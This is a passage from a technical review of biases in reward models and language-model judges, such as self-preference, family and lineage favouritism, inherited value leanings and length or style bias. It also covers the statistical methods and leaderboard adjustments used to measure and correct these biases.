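For an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, researchers had eight language models answer 977 chat prompts and scored the answers with reward models based on Llama, Qwen and Tulu. The Allen Institute makes Tulu by further training Meta's Llama base models. Reward models score on different scales, so the researchers ranked the eight answers to each prompt and averaged the ranks. Reward models based on each family ranked that family's answers higher than reward models based on the other two families did.

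The bias is statistically significant, but *RewardBench 2* calls it slight and shows its size only in a bar chart. An average rank also doesn't show how many points the bias adds to a score, so we can't subtract it from the gap between two policies' scores.

Reward models' tendency to favour outputs from language models of their own lineage comes partly from the preference data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include outputs from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. However, the tendency remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data.

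The comparison removes differences in quality that all the reward models detect equally well, but not differences in what each is good at detecting. In the main part of *RewardBench 2*, reward models based on Qwen do particularly well on mathematics, as Qwen's own models do. On mathematical prompts, a Qwen-based reward model might therefore rank Qwen's answers higher because it recognises more of the correct ones. This is less of a concern because the comparison uses chat prompts, though some of the preference could still come from the reward models' skill at recognising good answers.

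A similar comparison using the correlations from Fein and colleagues gives a different result. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B share a training pipeline but have different base models. If each favoured its own base, the Llama-based model should have the higher correlation with resemblance to Llama-3.1-8B and the lower correlation with resemblance to Qwen3-8B. Its correlation is 0.02 higher for both (0.19 against 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.08 against 0.06 for Qwen3-8B). Skywork-Qwen-0.6B has the lowest correlation of all five reward models with resemblance to Qwen3-0.6B, its own base.

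Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards the style of its own base model may inflate a policy's scores. Their correlations show little sign of such a bias, so the lineage analysis in *RewardBench 2* is better evidence for the warning. The two results needn't conflict. *RewardBench 2* looked at which model wrote each answer and ranked answers within a prompt, while Fein and colleagues measured how probable each text was and pooled the prompts. The larger differences between prompts could easily hide a slight bias in how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt.

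### Values that come from the base model

If a reward model does favour its base model's style, the cause may be what it learned before reward training. The clearest evidence comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), in which Christian, Kirk and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. That was about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Two of the models, one on each base, came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

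The question has no correct answer, so the difference can't be due to one group of models being more accurate. A follow-up with the same ten reward models, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the pattern held more generally. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency and communion words. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect.

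The researchers then looked at the probabilities that two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to the same words. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before any reward model was trained.

The team trained its own reward models from these two base models, with identical data and settings, to see how long the difference lasts. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with another dataset, reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that much data didn't close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two groups. Two published reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their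 developers had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

More preference data thus seems to weaken the inheritance, at a rate that depends on the base models and the method. But it doesn't reliably remove the lean in *RewardBench 2*, which also appeared among reward models trained on Tulu's dataset of about 270,000 pairs.

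The single-word experiments show that words probable under the base model can get higher scores when nothing else distinguishes the answers, but they are weaker evidence of how much this affects comparisons between policies. In an answer of several paragraphs, correctness, detail and format also affect the score, so a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may matter little. It would matter more on questions about personal decisions or ethics, where a policy whose advice stresses relationships could score better with a Gemma-based reward model than with a Llama-based one, for answers of the same quality.

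### Unfamiliar wording

An older line of research tests reward models on outputs unlike anything in their training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the same DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later used. The model had to pick the better of two summaries of a text. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then recorded how often the model still picked the right summary and how confident it was. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring summary. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

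| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar outputs harmed the reward model's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did. To vary the degree of unfamiliarity, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence also fell and matched accuracy even more closely than on the original summaries. The mismatch was therefore greatest for outputs slightly outside the training data. This is a problem in practice because a new policy's outputs are much more likely to be slightly unusual than scrambled.

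The close match between confidence and accuracy on heavily scrambled summaries is weak evidence of good calibration. If two nearly meaningless texts get about the same score, confidence and accuracy are both about 50%. LeVine and colleagues doubt whether the original preference labels still apply to such texts, and they don't claim that random word changes represent any real shift.

Their experiment also can't detect a bias between policies. Both summaries in a pair were unfamiliar in the same way, so any points that translation added to both scores would cancel.

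Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a newer and broader test of the effect of wording. They compared two types of reward model. An explicit one, the type described so far, computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the text. An implicit one uses the language model's probabilities directly:

score = β × log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x))

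Here P is the text's probability under the language model after preference training, P_ref is usually its probability under the same model before that training, and β is a constant. The formula closely resembles Δs_m, since both compare how probable a text is under different models. An implicit reward model's score therefore depends on exact wording by definition.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models on the same preference data, then tested them on answers that had been paraphrased or translated. The explicit reward models usually ranked these answers more accurately. The implicit ones did as well or better on new subjects (mathematics and code), so their weakness was specific to wording. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests this happens because training that raises an implicit reward model's score for one answer may leave the score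 of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Two policies that give the same answer in different words could therefore get different scores. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a related finding that the accuracy of implicit reward models dropped by up to 7% when a different policy had written the outputs.

All of these tests measure how well a reward model ranks outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a calibration still holds for a new policy. The researchers fitted a judge's scores to the probability of a correct answer, using answers from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku. They then froze the calibration and used the scores to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. The trusted labels for 25,600 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers came from an answer key that was not used in the calibration.

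Throughout training, the average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. The calibration carried over to a policy from another family and kept working as that policy changed, with a small and steady error. This is encouraging, but it covers only one new policy, a short training run and questions that have a right answer, which leave less room for style than open-ended ones. The error changes the gap in average score between two stages of Qwen3-1.7B's training by at most 0.02. It matters more when Qwen3-1.7B is compared with one of the four original models. If the calibration is exactly right on average for those models, Qwen3-1.7B would look 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than it is.

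## Tests of whether judges favour their own outputs

A judge that rates its own outputs highest may be biased, or it may have written the best ones, and the two are easy to confuse. In an experiment in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two language models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, answered the same instructions and then each judged whose answers were better. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the comparisons with Qwen as the judge, 50.0% with Llama as the judge, and 54.5% with a panel of three other models. If the panel was right, Qwen underrated its own answers, even though comparing its judgments with Llama's alone would suggest mild self-preference.

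To measure self-preference, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested. They have used human ratings, other judges, answer keys and pairs of outputs that seem equally good, and the choice greatly affects the results.

### Subtracting an independent rating

A judge may give its own outputs higher scores than people do simply because it is lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

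judge's score = a + β × human rating + γ × own + λ × family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. Each judge has a separate a, for its strictness, and a separate β, for how closely its scores follow the human ratings. The coefficient γ measures self-preference. With a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an output that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

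Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families wrote 5,364 outputs for 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each output on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the nine models, acting as judges, rated the same outputs. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low, especially on faithfulness to the source text.

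These estimates assume that judges and people share every bias except self-preference. If a judge favours long outputs more than people do, and also produces long outputs, the regression attributes the difference to self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but other features of style could still bias them.

Noise in the human ratings can also bias γ, the estimate of self-preference. Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality exactly, so γ should be 0, and half of the variance in the human ratings of each model's outputs is noise. The fitted β is then 0.5 instead of 1. If the judge's own outputs are one point better than the other models' outputs, the regression attributes only half a point to quality and the other half to γ. If they are worse, the error in γ is negative. This could account for part of the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. However, the main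 results persisted when Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models' outputs, and when they replaced the human ratings with scores from an uninvolved model family.

Chen and colleagues use other judges instead of people. Their DBG score (the name refers to the difference between a biased judge and a gold judge) is the judge's win rate for its own outputs minus the win rate that a panel of "gold" judges gives the same outputs. The panel, which also judged the Qwen and Llama answers above, consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the majority decides. The reasoning starts from the Bradley–Terry formula. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's output and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own output, then

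DBG score = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The score is zero if b is zero, however good the judge's outputs are. This assumes that the panel has little bias and that the judge differs from it only by favouring its own outputs. On 100 pairs of answers to instructions, the panel agreed with people 74% of the time, and it gave the stronger model an overall win rate of 66%, close to the 63% that people gave it.

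Chen and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness. On the general instructions, they compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG score was 41.7% for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. They concluded that larger models are less biased.

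A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same pattern. Suppose a tiny model should win 5% of its comparisons with a much larger one. If it judges by guessing, it picks its own answer 50% of the time, and its DBG score is 45% even though it has no preference for its own answers. The score also depends on the gap in quality between the models. A bias of b = 0.5 raises a judge's win rate by 12 points against an equal rival, but by only 3 points against one it would otherwise beat 5% of the time.

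### Comparing a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test that separates guessing from self-preference. They take only the cases in which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's. The judge compares its losing answer with the opponent's answer, and then compares another model's losing answer with that same opponent's answer. The estimate of self-preference, which they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline test, is

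excess = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's losing answer)

A judge that guesses votes for both about half the time, so its excess is zero.

The test covered 37,448 comparisons, using 16 models and nine datasets from four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, tests or answer keys determined which answer was better. For open-ended tasks, panels of other language models decided.

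On Chen and colleagues' general instructions, the smallest model, Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, looked the most biased because it voted for its own losing answers with an average probability of 49.8%. But it was 0.2 points more likely to vote for other models' losing answers, so its large DBG score was probably due to guessing rather than bias. The model with 32 billion parameters voted for its own losing answers only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 points more than for other models' losing answers.

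The Qwen2.5 models show a similar trend on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Parameters | Votes for own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

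Overall, Roytburg and colleagues report that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the baseline, and about half of the earlier results lose statistical significance. This doesn't prove that self-preference is always a tenth of earlier estimates. Measured self-preference counts every vote a judge casts for its own losing answer, so a judge that guesses scores 50%, all of which the baseline removes. The 10.4% also appears to be a simple average over experiments, in which judges that preferred other models' wrong answers partly cancel out those that preferred their own. For individual judges, the excess over the baseline reached 23.3 points (Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU). It was negative on news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for other models'.

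The test assumes that an unbiased judge would find both losing answers equally attractive. Losing to the same opponent doesn't guarantee this, because one answer may have lost narrowly and the other badly. A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake it made when answering, in which case it would vote for that answer whoever wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, the results were similar but less precise.

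### Pairs that look equally good

The Evaluator Quality Baseline uses only a judge's failures. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead use pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 newer models to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers.

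The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were near zero. One of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and the baseline was just as low. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, so its near-zero result doesn't show that it is fair.

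Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. For the baseline, they designate one answer in each pair and count how often the judge picks it in both presentation orders. Either answer may be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever style it prefers. A judge that likes detailed answers and writes them will therefore get a positive result, even if it would favour the same answers from any other model. The judge's own policy still gets an advantage, which is a problem when comparing policies, but the result isn't evidence that the judge recognises its own work or favours it as such.

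The matching is also rough. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Yang and colleagues checked the matching on cases they deliberately chose to be difficult. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the matching on 79.8% of the pairs.

### Several judges on the same outputs

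If several judges score the same outputs, we can test whether a model's outputs score better with its own judge than with the others, without knowing how good the outputs are. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked 20 elements for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, which removed differences in wording. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

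Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A judge like that seems to overrate its own selections whenever the other judges score them low. Individual judges still varied considerably, so an average near zero doesn't mean each one was fair. The experiment can't show whether judges prefer their own prose, because the models didn't write any.

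Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour ordinary text from their own model family. Judges from four families compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Each judge compared answers from another model in its family, never its own. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won. A pair counts as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

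| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the others' mixes self-preference with answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. Across the four families, the measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality.

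Part of the 6.7-point difference comes from the other judges favouring their own families. When the Llama judge compares a Qwen answer with a Llama answer, any favour it shows to Llama counts against Qwen. If all four judges favour their own families equally, each judge's favour accounts for three quarters of the difference, or about 5 points.

The other judges' agreement doesn't prove that they are right about quality. The result would look the same if Gemma's judge were better at recognising what is good in Gemma's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their statistical model, and the estimate of family preference hardly changed. But the two human labellers agreed on only two thirds of the original 400 pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

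Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison with three of these families. Their judges compared feedback on stories, some of it from smaller models in the judges' own families. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge gave the smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher, the Llama judge gave the smaller Llama model one 2.6 points higher, and the Qwen judge gave the smaller Qwen model one 2.8 points lower. Awuni and colleagues had found a 7.6-point preference in a judge based on the same large Qwen model, so a family preference measured on one task may not hold on another.

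### Relatives and students

Other studies also find that judges from only some model families favour their own family's outputs. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this preference in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or for other Llama models. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

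A judge may also favour an otherwise unrelated model that learned from its outputs. Developers often train a "student" model on text from a stronger one, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether a judge prefers its own student. The study's leakage score rises as judges favour the students related to them. It averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the training data itself, 19.3% when a model derived from the judge had written the data from the same instructions, 8.9% when the writer came from the same series of models as the judge, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. A shared brand name is therefore a poor guide to the risk, because two models from different companies may be more closely related through their training data than two models from the same company.

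Judges may prefer their relatives' answers partly because the text is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the average token in a relative's answer was about twice as probable under the judge as the average token in an unrelated model's. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. Fein and colleagues measured stylistic resemblance for reward models in a similar way, and both measures have the same weakness, because an answer may be predictable to a judge for reasons that also make it good. Awuni and colleagues therefore don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference.

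### Disguising who wrote an output

If judges favour outputs that they recognise as their own, disguising those outputs should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, explain their answers and judge one another. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, had a 73% win rate by its own judgements and 66% by the answer key. Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's explanation with synonyms. When a judge's own answer was wrong, this made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and more likely to choose the correct one. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so they hadn't just made the explanations worse.

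Disguising the answers more thoroughly had the opposite effect. When the judge first paraphrased the other model's explanation in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Rewriting can't remove this kind of bias without changing what the outputs say. The same bias could also raise the scores of other policies that make the same mistakes as the judge, even if they write in a completely different style.

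Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to three of the five judges. Only the largest of the three, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The two smaller judges preferred other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. The synonym experiment may therefore have changed how these two judged difficult questions without removing any self-preference.

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two Llama base models in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for the smaller model and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the larger one. This suggests style matters, but if the rewriting also made the answers more equal in quality, the score would fall even for a judge that guesses.

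Telling judges who produced an output has a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, though some mainly raised the scores of work labelled as their own and others mainly lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. With research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility. Developers can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote each output.

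### When the judge is related to one contestant

Favouritism can reverse the order of two closely matched models. If a model would win 48% of its comparisons with a rival under a neutral judge, a related judge that adds 5 points, as in the estimate from Awuni and colleagues' data, would raise that to 53%. Averaging the related judge's verdicts with those of three neutral judges would reduce the 5-point advantage to about 1.3 points.

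Even an effect that small could matter near the top of a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues note that neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by a language model, had a median gap of 1.09 points in win rate. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the leaderboard compares every model with a fixed opponent. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and they note that a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference they measured.

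Awuni and colleagues also counted how many verdicts depend on the choice of judges. A panel in which one judge was related to one contestant disagreed with a balanced panel of all four families on 18.5% of pairs. Not all of these differences are due to favouritism, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of verdicts. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of pairs, but mainly because its verdicts depended on the order in which the answers were presented.

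The bias does less harm when the judge is equally related to both models being compared, such as two versions of one model, because a shared bias cancels out. When the judge is related to only one of them, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference or family preference from its scores. This requires human ratings of similar outputs, and the correction may not carry over to other tasks. In their data, most judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

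## Adjusting scores for length and style

If a scorer gives long answers extra points, an obvious remedy is to estimate those points and subtract them. This requires only the scores and a countable feature, such as length or the number of headings, and no trusted labels. The hard part is deciding how many of the extra points are undeserved.

### Subtracting the usual score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score has two parts:

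score = calibrated score + b(length)

where b is a bonus that depends only on length. The simplest version of their method estimates the bonus for a 1,000-character output by averaging the scores of all outputs within some distance d of 1,000 characters, then subtracts that average. Suppose outputs near 1,000 characters average 3 and outputs near 2,000 average 5. A shorter output that scored 4 then gets 1, and a longer one that scored 5.5 gets 0.5, so the shorter one takes the lead.

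The result depends on d, because a small d leaves too few outputs to average and a large one mixes lengths that earn different bonuses. The second version therefore uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it takes a fixed fraction of the outputs, the ones nearest that length, and fits a straight line to their scores, giving nearer outputs more weight. The line's value at that length is the estimated bonus. The method then refits the line several times, giving less weight to outputs whose scores are far from the line, so that a few odd scores can't distort it.

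Both versions assume that long and short outputs are equally good on average. If they aren't, the usual score for a given length partly reflects real quality, and the method subtracts that too. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that can be set to remove only part of the estimated bonus, but the scores don't determine what it should be.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two outputs, the regression raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. The local average raised it by 2.93 points, and a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.18. Corrected scores also worked better in training than the originals. One Llama model's average on eight other benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after training on a reward model's original scores, but only to 61.9 after training on the corrected ones.

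A test that compares policies gave more mixed results. Eight reward models with a strong length bias ranked 184 language models by their answers to the same 805 prompts. Huang and colleagues compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Against votes from February 2024, the regression raised the average rank correlation from 0.84 to 0.95. Against votes from August, which covered more models, the average rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, and the correlation fell for two of the eight reward models. Against the August votes adjusted for length, the average rose from 0.85 to 0.92, and the correlation rose for all eight. The corrected rankings therefore matched the length-adjusted August votes better than the unadjusted ones.

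### Leaderboards that control for style

In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, the leaderboard on which a GPT-4 judge compares every model's answers with a fixed opponent's. A regression predicts each verdict from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and the leaderboard then reports the win rate that the regression predicts for a length difference of zero. Length enters as

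tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the differences)

which levels off. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival counts as 0.76, and one two standard deviations longer as 0.96.

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could still win by writing more. They asked five models for normal, concise and verbose answers and compared the win rates. A measure of how much the win rates varied fell from 27.9% on the original leaderboard to 11.0% with length control.

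Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, already used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each language model's strength from the votes. Style control adds a term:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · z)

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ holds a coefficient for each. Each difference is relative to the total, so for length it is

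(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before a further normalisation. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33.

The regression estimates strengths and coefficients together. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, so one unit on the normalised scale turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning. The next largest, for lists, was 0.031. Controlling for style changed some models' ranks considerably:

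| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Each coefficient thus depends on which other features are in the regression, and so do the models' ranks. Claude 3 Opus, for example, can rank 8th, 10th, 14th or 16th.

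In April 2025 the site, now called Arena, extended the list to include the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Decoder reported that the existing style control alone moved Llama 4 from second place to fifth.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more features to the regression in May 2026, when it began counting votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. For its search leaderboard, Arena returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also controls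 for loading time.

### Reward models that penalise long answers

These adjustments estimate the length effect from the scores or votes they are given. Developers can instead try to prevent the effect by choosing training data that doesn't favour long answers, but this can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both about 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

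| Reward model | Concise answer | Padded answer | Concise, after removal | Padded, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The first two columns of results show how often each original reward model preferred the correct answer. DeBERTa, the oldest, favoured long answers, and the four newer ones penalised them. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training reward models with and without the curation.

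The same Skywork-Llama-8B model gave higher scores to longer outputs on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. Longer outputs there may contain more useful content, while the padding in the mathematics test added none. A correction based on that correlation would lower the scores of long outputs and increase the existing penalty for padding.

### Removing a length direction

The last two columns of the table show the effect of a correction inside the reward model. A reward model converts each text into a list of numbers, its activations h, and its last layer computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded correct answers and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. They then removed the part of each new output's activations that lies along p:

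h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the last layer is linear, with weights w, the score changes by −(p · h)(p · w), where p · h is the strength of the length signal in the output and p · w is its weight in the score. Since p · w can be positive or negative, the same procedure can correct a preference for long answers or a penalty on them.

After the adjustment, the gap between padded and concise answers shrank for all five reward models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa was then slightly below chance on both kinds of answer, so its earlier success with padded answers must have come mostly from their length.

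Fein and colleagues then tested best-of-N selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 mathematics questions, and each reward model picked one. The table shows how often the pick was correct, with no correction, with the length direction removed, and with the regression from Huang and colleagues:

| Reward model | No correction | Direction removed | Regression on length |
|---|---|---|---|
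| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

Removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four had little to correct, because their scores barely correlated with length among answers to the same question (absolute correlation of 0.03 or less).

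For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers built a new direction from long and short answers to such prompts. They then used the length-controlled win rate to compare the answers each reward model picked before and after they removed this direction. The answers picked after removal won 51% to 54% of the time for four reward models and 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

### Why a correction fitted across prompts can fail within one

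Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the regression on length cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from the 0.32 mentioned earlier to 0.04, as intended. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average was already low and rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation within prompts went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a slight bias toward long answers became a stronger bias toward short ones.

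Suppose one prompt asks for a fact, and its two answers, of 50 and 100 words, both score 2. Another prompt asks for an essay, and its two answers, of 500 and 550 words, both score 6.5. The reward model has no length bias within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that line puts the shorter answer to each prompt about half a point ahead.

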